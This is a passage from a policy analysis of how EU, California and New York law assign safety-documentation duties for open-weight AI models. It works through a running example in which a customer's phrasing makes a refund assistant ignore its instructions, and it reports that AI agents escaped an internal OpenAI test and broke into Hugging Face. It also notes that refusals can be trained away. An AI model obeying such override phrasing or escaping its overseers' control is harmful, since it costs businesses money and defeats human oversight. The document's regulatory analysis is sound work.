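- assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm
- report serious incidents
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and attack

The Commission does not think a free licence is enough reason to excuse the developer of a model with systemic risk from documenting it. Such risks include AI acting outside human control, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Anyone can download the weights and look for these dangers, but few people could repeat the developer's tests, and an attacker might find the dangers first.

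A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that it is not among the most advanced, but not that safeguards have made it safe, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage the risk rather than as evidence that there is none. This rule is especially sensible for open weights, since people who download a model can train its refusals away.

Some of these duties are hard to carry out for an open model. Providers have to assess and reduce systemic risk throughout a model's life, but the developer of an open model cannot see most of what people do with it or fix their copies, though it can report the incidents it hears about. Developers therefore have a reason to do most of the work before release, while they can still change the model or decide not to publish it.

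### What counts as a free licence

The guidelines require a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without payment. The Apache licence in the refund example qualifies. A licence fails if it:

- allows only research or non-commercial use
- forbids people to pass the model on
- requires services above a certain size to get a separate licence
- requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses

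Llama 3.1 does not qualify for the exemption because its licence requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. The refund company will never have that many users, but Meta still loses the exemption, so companies of every size are entitled to Meta's documentation.

A licence may also forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and do not unfairly target particular users. A ban on using a model to develop weapons would probably be allowed. Google's ban on sexual chatbots in the Gemma licence is harder to justify on these grounds when all the users are adults.

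The Commission is more lenient than the Open Source Initiative, whose definition requires permission to use a system for any purpose. The AI Act also does not require the training code and data details that the Initiative asks for. A model can therefore count as open source for the exemption without meeting the Initiative's definition.

To keep the exemption, the developer must also not make money from access to the model. It may not charge for commercial use, require users to buy support, or offer the model only on its own website with advertisements. It may sell optional support or a premium version with more features, as long as the free model remains fully usable. A laboratory that gives away the weights and charges for access to the same model on its own servers would therefore probably keep the exemption. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the same arrangement might make the free release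 commercial.

The guidelines treat collecting personal data from downloaders as payment, unless the developer uses the data only for the model's security and gains nothing commercially. This affects registration schemes like the one for Apertus 1.5. A developer could probably keep a list of email addresses for security warnings without losing the exemption. If its sales team used the same list for advertising, the developer would have to produce all the documents that the exemption had waived.

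### When a modifier becomes a provider

The AI Act does not specify when someone who changes a model takes on a provider's duties. Under the European Commission's interpretation, they do so only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the change must have used more than a third as much computation as the original training.

For many language models, the amount of computation is roughly

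C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations to produce the model's output and about four to work out how to adjust the weights.

The original model in the refund example has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

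A third of this is 2.1 × 10^24. The hobbyist trained the same 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^8 = 4.2 × 10^19 operations

The hobbyist would have needed about 50,000 times as much computation to become a provider. Both calculations use the same number of parameters, so they differ only in the amount of text. The hobbyist would need more than 5 trillion tokens of customer-support conversations, far more than any shop has. The compressor did no training, so would not become a provider either.

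The threshold is relative so that the rule applies equally to small and large models. Training on a given amount of text takes more computation for a large model, so a fixed threshold would cover people who made only minor changes to one. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the threshold, but it expects the number to grow as people use more computation to modify models.

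A modifier may not know how much computation went into the original, since under the Code's form only the authorities receive this figure. If the modifier cannot estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25 operations for an original with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for any other. In the refund example, the replacement threshold would be about 3.3 × 10^22 operations. The hobbyist would still have used only about 1/800 of that, but a company that trained the model on 80 billion tokens of medical text would be just above the threshold. That company would have to document its work only because the original developer had not disclosed how much computation it used.

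A modifier that becomes a provider has limited duties. Under (a) and (b), it must add a description of its changes to the existing documentation. Its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it used. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have it too, and the modifier takes on all the extra duties for models with systemic risk.

Limiting the documents to the change is reasonable, because the modifier knows little about the original training. But computation is a poor guide to whether a change affects safety. The Qwen programming model whose safety score fell 13.5 points in Han and Takahashi's tests almost certainly took far less than a third of the original computation to make. The rule of thumb excludes nearly everyone in the hobbyist's position, including those whose changes damage safeguards most.

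The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that a particular small modification was significant. But it would first have to find out about it, and a hobbyist who publishes free of charge may not be acting commercially.

### Who owes documents in the refund chain

Small changes to the refund example produce quite different results:

| Situation | Documents for authorities and companies, (a) and (b) | Copyright policy and training summary, (c) and (d) |
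|---|---|---|
| Apache licence, 15 trillion training tokens | Nobody | Developer |
| Licence with a limit on the number of users | Developer | Developer |
| Apache licence, 24 trillion training tokens | Developer, plus the systemic-risk duties | Developer |
| A company trains the Apache model on 6 trillion more tokens and sells the result | That company, for its changes only | Developer for the original data, that company for the added data |
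| The developer clearly excludes the EU, but the refund company uses the model there | Refund company | Refund company |

In the original example, nobody has to write the documents in (a) and (b). The developer is exempt, the hobbyist and the compressor are not providers, and the platform only hosts the files. The refund company is responsible for its assistant but not for documenting the model inside it. Since August 2026, the company has had to make sure customers know they are talking to an AI system.

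If the licence set a limit on users, the developer would owe documentation to companies that build on its model. But the developer would not know that the refund company existed, and the documents would describe the model as it was before the hobbyist and the compressor changed it.

If the developer had trained the same model on 24 trillion tokens, the total would be about 1.01 × 10^25 operations, just above the threshold for systemic risk. Providers' estimates may be off by up to 30%, so a developer this close to the threshold could honestly arrive at a figure on either side. An estimate just below the threshold would release the developer from documenting the model for companies and from all the extra safety duties.

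A company that trained the Apache model on 6 trillion more tokens would use about 2.5 × 10^24 operations and become a provider. The original training also counts towards the new model's total, so training on 9 trillion more tokens instead would bring that total to about 1.01 × 10^25 operations. The company would then take on the systemic-risk duties, even though the original developer had none of them.

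A developer can exclude the EU by stating clearly that nobody may use its model there. If the refund company obtains the model elsewhere and puts the assistant on the EU market anyway, the company becomes the model's provider under the guidelines. It would then have to document training it did not carry out, on data it has never seen. Choosing another model would be much safer for the company.

### Companies that build high-risk systems

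The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or act as safety components in certain products. An assistant that answers questions about orders and issues refunds is probably not high-risk, but if the company used the same model to rank job applicants, that system would be.

The company would then have to manage the system's risks, write technical documentation, keep logs, provide instructions, arrange for human oversight, and ensure the system was accurate and secure. These duties would apply even if the model inside the system were free. The company would need information that only the original developer has, as it would under the Cyber Resilience Act.

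Article 25 of the Act requires component suppliers to agree in writing to give the maker of a high-risk system the information it needs. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose AI models. A developer that owes no documents under Article 53 might therefore still owe information under Article 25. It is unclear how this would work when the maker of the system has downloaded a modified copy of the model and has never been in contact with the developer.

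These questions have become less urgent because EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the rules now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The delay does not directly affect the AI Office's powers over model providers, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out while lawmakers were still negotiating it. But the delay gives companies that use open models less reason to press developers for test results until the end of 2027.

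### Enforcement since August 2026

The rules for model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, require providers to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Withdrawing an open-weight model would stop only new downloads from the developer's page.

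Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties. Mätzler's firm represents model providers, and he describes the supervision before August as very cooperative.

Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that some developers of the "most advanced" models had to explain how they protect their models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright law. It chose developers that had not published the training summary or had not answered earlier informal questions.

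Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not name the companies, so it is not publicly known whether any of them develop open-weight models. Such developers could have received requests, because those who qualify for the open-source exemption still need a copyright policy and a training summary. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, and none replied immediately. All except Anthropic have released open weights.

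The developer of an open model would find it difficult to answer the question about monitoring, and would mostly have to describe what it did before release.

Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred at their companies, how these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

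The Commission unit that evaluates models has only 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The research group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In November, it and two other organisations sent EU leaders an open letter calling for full enforcement. They pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to check claims about computation and test results. In the refund example, the developer's own estimate of its training computation determines whether it owes any documents under (a) and (b).

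Companies that build on a model can also complain about its provider. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the complaint can concern any of the duties in Articles 53 to 55. The company emails a signed form, explains why it qualifies and gives enough detail for the Commission to assess the case. The company has to identify itself, and PPC Land notes that the model's provider can see the file when defending itself. A company may hesitate to accuse a provider it depends on. This is less of a problem with open weights, because the provider cannot take back a model the company has already downloaded.

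The complaint route would still do little for the refund company. The company could complain if the developer had published no training summary, but not about the developer's failure to warn it about the phrasing, because the exemption removes the duty to keep companies informed. It also could not use this route against the hobbyist or the compressor, since neither is a provider.

### Arguments for and against the exemption

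The Act's preamble gives two reasons for the exemption. Free models help research and the European economy, and a developer that publishes the weights, the architecture and information on use is already very transparent. There is also a practical reason, which is that documentation takes time. A university that earns nothing from its model might publish fewer models if it had to prepare two sets of documents and keep them current for years. The Apertus team voluntarily documented its model in detail, but a smaller team might not be able to.

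The exemption may lead developers to publish more information. A developer that wants the exemption has to describe the model's limitations where everyone can read them, including hobbyists, people who compress the model and researchers looking for flaws. Without the exemption, a developer can give its documentation to companies privately and protect its trade secrets.

If lawmakers abolished the exemption, some developers might exclude the EU from their licences. The refund company would have fewer models to choose from, and if it used a model whose licence excluded the EU, it would risk becoming that model's provider.

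But the preamble's second reason is weak. The Commission still requires the copyright policy and the training summary because weights reveal little about the training data. Weights reveal just as little about the developer's safety tests, so releasing them does not replace a summary of those tests either.

The exemption also removes the duty to update documentation for open models, where updates matter most because users have to repair or replace their own copies. Telling users about a flaw takes little work compared with training the model. If an exempt developer already publishes a model card, it could spend an afternoon adding a dated paragraph about the flaw.

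The exemption also does not depend on how much money the developer has. Alibaba or OpenAI could claim it on the same terms as a university for a freely licensed model below the systemic-risk threshold. The threshold is meant to exclude the most dangerous models, but it measures computation, an imperfect guide to capability. A developer that trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one does not have to count the computation that trained the stronger model. The Commission can designate an unusually capable model below the threshold as having systemic risk, but by then people may have downloaded it many thousands of times.

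The argument about cost justifies sparing a university from preparing a full technical file for the authorities. It is a much weaker reason to let a large company leave its description of a model's limitations unchanged after learning that the published model has a serious flaw.

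## The frontier AI laws of California and New York

Publishing weights under a free licence excuses a developer from much of the EU AI Act's paperwork, but California and New York make no such exception. Their laws apply only to models that took an enormous amount of computation to train. The developer of such a model must publish information about it whether people download the weights or pay to use the model on the developer's servers.

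### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The law's text (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

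Later training counts towards the total. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the original training and another 3 × 10^25 to teach the model to reason and follow instructions. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so this is a frontier model, although neither stage reached the threshold alone.

By the time it releases a frontier model, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report giving:

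- its website and a way for people to contact it
- the release date
- the languages and types of output the model supports
- the intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on use

A model card that includes these items is enough. None of them concerns safety tests, and an analysis by the California State Assembly calls this a "high-level" report.

A large developer must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

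Large developers must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce these risks. They must review it every year and publish any important change, with their reasons, within 30 days. The law does not prescribe particular tests, but it requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Developers therefore have a reason to promise little in their frameworks, since promises that were once voluntary are now legally binding.

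The penalties apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that published nothing would break the law without risking a fine under it.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's thresholds, its way of counting later training and its transparency report almost word for word. The main differences are:

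| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it happened |
| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Registration | None | Large developers file a statement, renew it at least every two years and share the cost of supervision |
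| Exceptions | None for universities | Academic research at New York colleges, and the state's Empire AI consortium |
| Changes to the rules | A state department recommends new definitions each year | A new office can write further rules |

In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

New York's new office could matter most for open weights because it may require developers to publish more than the Act does. One example in the Act is information about what happened after an incident.

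### How the laws treat a weight release

Both laws define deploying a model as making it available to others "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Publishing the weights permits all of these, so it counts as deployment. Sharing a model mainly so that others can evaluate it does not count. A developer could therefore give security partners early access, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, and wait to publish its report until it released the weights to everyone.

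Neither law has an open-source exemption. Both cover foreseeable risks from deployment, which they define to include letting others modify the model, so large developers have a reason to assess what others could turn a model into. If anyone can cheaply train away a model's refusals, a developer that tests only the original version has left out a foreseeable risk. But neither law explicitly requires a worst-case test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

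The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in a similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model, so a developer could not exclude its model's knowledge of weapons just because older open models have the same knowledge.

Developers have few duties after release. They must publish a new report if they release a substantially modified version, and they must report critical safety incidents to the state. They do not have to update the report on the existing version or warn anyone who downloaded it. The incident reports are exempt from public-records laws. The states will publish only anonymised summaries, from 2027 in California and 2028 in New York, and a hobbyist who had fine-tuned the model would probably learn nothing useful from these.

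Some of the incident rules are also poorly suited to open weights. One type of critical safety incident is unauthorised access to, or modification of, the weights that causes death or injury, but an open licence authorises everyone to access and modify them.

A company that modifies a model has no duties under these laws unless it is also a frontier developer. On the most natural reading, this means it must have used more than 10^26 operations itself. Suppose a developer trains an open model with 9 × 10^25 operations, and another company adds 2 × 10^25. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 exceeds the threshold, but neither company passed it alone, so on this reading neither has to write a report. New York's law also preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else caused a harm, and a company that modified the model would be an obvious party to blame.

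### Which developers meet the thresholds

According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above 10^26 operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen others were between 10^25 and 10^26. Neither gpt-oss nor any Chinese model was among the three. OpenAI is a large frontier developer because of GPT-4.5, but the required reports cover only frontier models, so it could release another model the size of gpt-oss without writing a report.

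These figures are estimates, and developers have released much stronger models since May. Outsiders can count an open-weight model's parameters from the download, but the calculation also requires knowing how much text the developer trained it on. Moonshot has not disclosed that figure for Kimi K3, so the public cannot use this method to tell whether Moonshot is a frontier developer.

Many large open models also take fewer operations to train because each token passes through only some of the weights. If a model has a trillion weights but uses 50 billion for each token, the developer would need to train it on more than 300 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. A very capable Chinese model could therefore be well below the threshold.

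Alibaba, Meta and Google easily exceed the revenue threshold. A specialist laboratory such as Moonshot or Z.AI has to count its affiliates' revenue towards the threshold, but an investor is an affiliate only if it controls the laboratory. Neither law exempts foreign companies. New York's law covers models that people develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, which probably includes a model that New Yorkers can download. Collecting a fine from a company with no American assets would be difficult.

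OpenAI's card for gpt-oss came out before SB 53 took effect but contains most of the summaries the law requires from large developers. Z.AI's card for GLM-5.3 would probably fall short, because hacking is the only danger it covers.

Compliance is hard to judge even among companies that are clearly covered. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53" (quoted by Mission Local).

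### Enforcement and federal opposition

The first public allegation under SB 53 concerned a hosted model. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it believed it had complied, and the attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

Later that year, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from an internal test and broken into Hugging Face. Mission Local reported that about 700 agents took part. California's Office of Emergency Services said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for an incident report. The attorney general announced an investigation, and OpenAI's leaders called for a stronger law. If this attack fell below the reporting threshold, an ordinary flaw in a downloaded model would too.

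A new California bill, the Assure Act, would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more developers (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 7 December 2026).

The federal government has been trying to override state AI laws. Congress considered a ten-year ban on them in 2025 but dropped it. That November, 36 state attorneys general opposed another attempt in the annual defence bill (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). In December President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The order also created a task force to sue states and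 threatened some of their federal funding.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress could override one. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress do so as part of a light national framework. By September, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing their requirement to publish transparency reports, American developers of the largest open models would have to publish such reports only where another law, such as the EU's, required it.

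Federal lawmakers could also copy the states. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) presents California's experience as evidence for a national policy and notes that SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. The Illinois law goes further by requiring outside evaluations.

### The refund model and a much larger one

The original model in the refund example took 6.3 × 10^24 operations to train, about one-sixteenth of the threshold, so nobody in the chain has to produce any documents under either state's law. The refund company wouldn't have to produce any even if its model were larger, because the laws cover model developers, not the businesses that use their models.

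Now suppose the developer had trained 700 billion parameters on 25 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^11) × (2.5 × 10^13) = 1.05 × 10^26 operations

A frontier developer with $2 billion in revenue must publish a framework and a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, but one with $40 million in revenue must publish only the basic report, even if investors have given it billions. This is a strange result for open weights, since a laboratory that gives its models away may have little revenue however much it spends on training.

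The hobbyist who fine-tunes this larger model on 100 million tokens uses about 4.2 × 10^20 operations and has no obligations under either law. The people running the compressed version receive no documents about it.

The laws do not require the developer to tell anyone when it discovers the refund phrasing eight months later. Even if thieves used the phrasing to take $1,000 from each of 10,000 shops, the $10 million total would be one-hundredth of the amount that counts as catastrophic.

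A more dangerous discovery might not trigger a report either. Suppose the developer finds that an hour of fine-tuning makes the model give expert advice on biological weapons. Until someone is harmed, this probably isn't a critical safety incident. The laws prohibit the developer from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so it could not keep telling people that the risk was low. But they protect statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and that protection may cover the original report if the developer leaves it online. The developer would have a clear duty to correct the report only if it had promised to do so in its own framework.

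### Thresholds based on size

California's legislature limited SB 53 to the largest models to track the most serious risks without burdening smaller companies. Only a few laboratories have the staff to assess whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and a regulator can supervise a few companies more closely than thousands. The investment firm a16z argues that state AI bills impose costs on small developers with no ties to those states. The firm invests in such companies, but its concern is reasonable, and the final thresholds in both laws largely address it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports compulsory transparency as a starting point because detailed rules could not keep up with the technology.

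The weakness of this approach is that the amount of computation used to train a model does not measure how dangerous it is. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he warned that "smaller, specialized models" could become as dangerous as the large ones it covered, or more so. SB 1047 would also have covered some fine-tuned models. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller developers' models may pose catastrophic risks in future.

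Earlier versions of both laws included provisions to address this, but lawmakers dropped them. The RAISE Act would have covered models trained on a stronger model's outputs if the computation cost at least $5 million, probably in response to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. CSIS points out that such a rule could miss small, powerful models made in other ways. SB 53 would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if less wealthy developers began to create substantial catastrophic risk. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can designate a dangerous model below its threshold without new legislation.

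California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and must consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered. For open weights, a capability test would be easier to verify than a count of training operations, because anyone with the weights and enough hardware could repeat the test.

Chae and colleagues point out that the California and EU disclosure laws mainly apply to models above their computation thresholds, while many of the most-downloaded open models have poor safety documentation. A developer could write the basic report in an hour, so the cost of assessing catastrophic risks is no reason to exempt anyone from it. But requiring the report for every popular model would do little for the refund company, which would get a contact address and a list of intended uses. The developer would still have no duty to add the phrasing after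 learning of it.

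## Proposals for dividing the duty

In the original refund example, probably no one is legally required to warn the company about the phrasing that makes its model ignore instructions. Researchers, companies and non-profits have proposed ways to divide safety documentation work among developers, modifiers, platforms and product makers. Others doubt that any amount of documentation is enough for the most dangerous models and would restrict who can download them.

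### A safety card for each model

After surveying popular models on Hugging Face, Chae and colleagues proposed three documents that would work together: a safety card with the facts about a model, an acceptable use policy, and an AI-specific licence that would make the policy binding.

The card covers a model's origins before its behaviour. The developer names the model that the new one was built from and any model whose outputs influenced it. For example, a laboratory might train its model on answers written by another company's closed model. The new model could learn the closed model's refusal patterns without sharing any of its weights. The card therefore has entries for synthetic training data, imitation of another model's answers and feedback from an AI judge.

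In a later part, the developer records how the model responded when testers tried to misuse it through direct harmful requests, reworded requests, role-play and pressure that builds over several messages. The developer also gives the size of the test set, the date and whether a person or an AI model judged the answers. One checkbox covers prompts that tell the model to ignore its previous instructions, which is close to the refund phrasing. Another entry covers the time or effort needed to remove the safeguards.

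Chae and colleagues make benchmark scores optional because they think readers can make little sense of a model's safety properties without knowing which systems shaped it. Putting this background first suits a researcher better than the refund company, which mainly needs to know how often a customer can override its instructions.

The test results apply only to the exact release the developer tested. Someone who modifies the model may refer to the original card but not copy it word for word. They should add their changes to the ancestry section and repeat the safety tests after a significant modification. If the hobbyist and the compressor had both done this, the company could have traced its model to the developer and seen which version was last tested. The card also has space for a contact address and the date of the next review. But it describes the model at release, and the developer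 has no firm duty to revise it if it discovers a flaw.

Chae and colleagues consider the objection that compulsory disclosure often does not help its readers. Legal scholars have found that privacy notices and nutrition labels do little to inform people and can crowd out more useful information. Chae and colleagues reply that readers of model cards have more technical skill than ordinary consumers. Some institutions check models carefully. The University of Oxford's *Use Open-Source AI models safely*, for example, tells staff to confirm that a model's publisher is credible and that the file is intact before they use it with university data.

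The reply is less convincing for a shop that wants a customer-service assistant. The full template has dozens of entries, and an employee could easily miss the one that matters. A short summary at the top, listing the parent model, the changes and the date of the last safety test, would probably help more than another page of checkboxes.

Developers also have an incentive to present their models favourably. Chae and colleagues hope that developers will find it harder to report selectively if the card, the use policy and the licence have to agree. This seems optimistic, since the same developer writes or chooses all three. Chae and colleagues also suggest checks by outside auditors and platforms, which is a stronger proposal. Anyone with the weights can test a claim that the model resists jailbreaks, but it is much harder to check whether the developer trained it on a closed model's answers.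 Chae and colleagues consider this the most important part of the card, and it is also where readers have to trust the developer most.

### Use policies and licences

If the developer in the refund example had posted a policy on its website forbidding anyone to let the model make payments without human approval, the policy probably would not have bound the refund company.

The Apache licence sets conditions for redistributing the model but none on what people use it for. Chae and colleagues argue that the licence therefore does not allow for a separate list of forbidden uses, and will often override one.

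Another reason is that the refund company never agreed to the policy and had never visited the developer's website. A copyright holder can give permission without the recipient's consent, but a restriction generally needs the recipient's agreement, or at least fair notice. US courts have been reluctant to enforce terms that a website merely links to, as in *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014).

Copyright may not protect model weights, because it requires a human author and no person wrote the numbers. Courts have not settled this. If weights are unprotected, people may not need a licence to copy them, and a developer would have to rely on contract law to enforce its terms against people it has never dealt with.

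Meta avoids the conflict with the Apache licence by making its use policy part of the Llama licence, but it still has to find and pursue violators. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, mentions allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban. Usually only the rights holder or its agent can enforce a licence. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include AI companies and civil-society groups, suggests in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* that enforcement may need funding. It also warns that use restrictions may push people away from the safest models and towards those with fewer conditions.

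Chae and colleagues propose rewriting the Apache licence for models. Their draft attaches Meta's policy for Llama 4 and lets the developer end the licence of anyone who seriously breaches it. Anyone who modifies the model must say so in a model card and keep the attribution notices from the original card. If they distribute a model made from the original or its outputs, the new model's name must begin with the original's.

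The naming rule might help the refund company more than the use policy would. The compressor's file would carry the developer's model name, so the company would know whose warnings to look for. But the draft requires modifiers to disclose only that they made a change. The hobbyist would not have to explain how fine-tuning affected the model's safeguards or complete the safety card's test section.

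In the EU, a developer that adopted the new licence with a broad use policy might also lose the AI Act's open-source exemption, because the European Commission accepts only narrow use restrictions in a free licence. The developer would then owe documentation to companies that build on its model, and those companies might find the documentation more useful than the policy.

Developers could rarely afford to sue hobbyists, many of them anonymous, over a missing notice. Chae and colleagues would therefore also rely on users to report violations and on platforms to hide or remove models repeatedly linked to misuse. Partnership on AI points out that platforms enforce their rules through user accounts, so they have more power over uploaders than over people who only download. This limited power over downloaders is a serious weakness in policing misuse, but it matters less for documentation because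 uploaders write the model cards.

### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

The framework by Tse and colleagues sorts releases into three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even if other people remove the safeguards. The developer can publish the weights, but still has to document the model, follow basic safety practices and collect feedback about its effects. A yellow-zone model needs further protections and a restricted or gradual release. The developer of a red-zone model suspends the release. The framework therefore requires documentation for every open release, but does not treat it as enough to justify a dangerous one.

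Tse and colleagues also say developers should retest the affected parts of a model after any material change to its training data, later training, architecture, tools or method of release. The refund chain contains at least two such changes, since the hobbyist added customer-support conversations and the company connected the model to a system that can pay out money.

The framework addresses this rule to developers, but Tse and colleagues think modifiers, platforms and product makers need internal safety processes too. Having all of them run every test would be wasteful. The refund company has the strongest reason to test thoroughly, because its version includes everyone else's changes and it has revenue to pay for the work. The hobbyist could simply record the fine-tuning data and whether anyone tested the model afterward. The company's tests might still miss the phrasing, so it would also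 need the developer's warning.

The developer cannot watch how people use downloaded copies, so Tse and colleagues suggest that it instead study abuse of similar hosted models, examine published derivatives, and share warnings with other organisations. Platforms and product makers would take over some of the monitoring and identity checks. In the refund example, the developer could try the phrasing on the most popular derivatives of its model and tell the platform which ones failed.

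This arrangement makes good use of what each party can see, but does not settle who would pay. The framework is also voluntary and covers only models whose dangerous capabilities approach or match those of frontier models. For releases well below that level, it recommends simpler evaluations and self-governance by the community and industry. An ordinary 70-billion-parameter customer service model would probably get this lighter treatment, although a customer could still trick it into paying refunds.

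Tse and colleagues cite guidance from TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee. TC260 prepared the latest version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), under the direction of the country's internet regulator and published it on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework warns that people can remove or bypass an open model's safeguards and that nobody can repair every copy. It also criticises closed models as hard for outsiders to audit.

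Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the previous version the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. That version recognised that flaws in a base model could spread to fine-tuned copies. Its technical remedy was only that assessment of such flaws "should be strengthened", which Carnegie found unsatisfying.

According to Tse and colleagues' summary, TC260 also wants model providers and open-source communities to agree on rules, tell users about risks and security responsibilities, and specify prohibited uses. A developer that followed this advice would mention its use policy in the model card, which Alibaba did not do for Qwen. But information given at download does not help with a flaw discovered eight months later.

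### Responsibility that follows control

Dries Buytaert proposed on his site dri.es that responsibility should follow control. He once favoured a regulator that would approve software as the US government approves drugs, but changed his mind because a general-purpose model has too many uses to approve one by one. He now prefers a comparison with cars, where each rule applies to those who could have prevented the harm. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards, drivers need licences, and in many states a bar can be liable for serving a drunk customer who later hurts someone.

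For AI, Buytaert gives duties to developers, platforms and product makers, and would also hold users responsible for deliberate misuse. His final list omits people who fine-tune or compress models, although he acknowledges their role earlier in the essay. By his principle, they should be responsible for the changes they make.

Partnership on AI divides the work in more detail. It held a workshop with GitHub, the code-hosting company, in April 2024, and then listed 15 safety measures with a main and sometimes a supporting party for each. Applied to the refund chain, the measures closest to documentation look like this:

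| Task | Main responsibility | Supporting role |
|---|---|---|
| Model card and guidance on safe use | Developer | Hobbyist, compressor |
| Tests for safety and misuse | Developer | Hobbyist, compressor, company |
| Review of the documentation | Platform | None listed |
| Safeguards for a particular use | Hobbyist, compressor, company | None listed |
| Monitoring misuse and feedback | Developer, company | Hobbyist, compressor, platform |
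| Channels for reporting incidents | Developer, platform, company | Hobbyist, compressor |

Hobbyists who modify models and people who compress them have only a supporting role in documentation, even though nobody else knows exactly what they changed. Partnership on AI expected these modifiers to need closer attention from policymakers as their part of the industry matured. Later in 2024, it expanded its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* to cover them, along with platforms and application developers.

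The platform's role is also uncertain. Partnership on AI suggests that a platform could check whether a model card is complete and clear before publishing certain models. It warns that such reviews might slow projects that release new versions often and make the platform a publisher instead of a neutral host.

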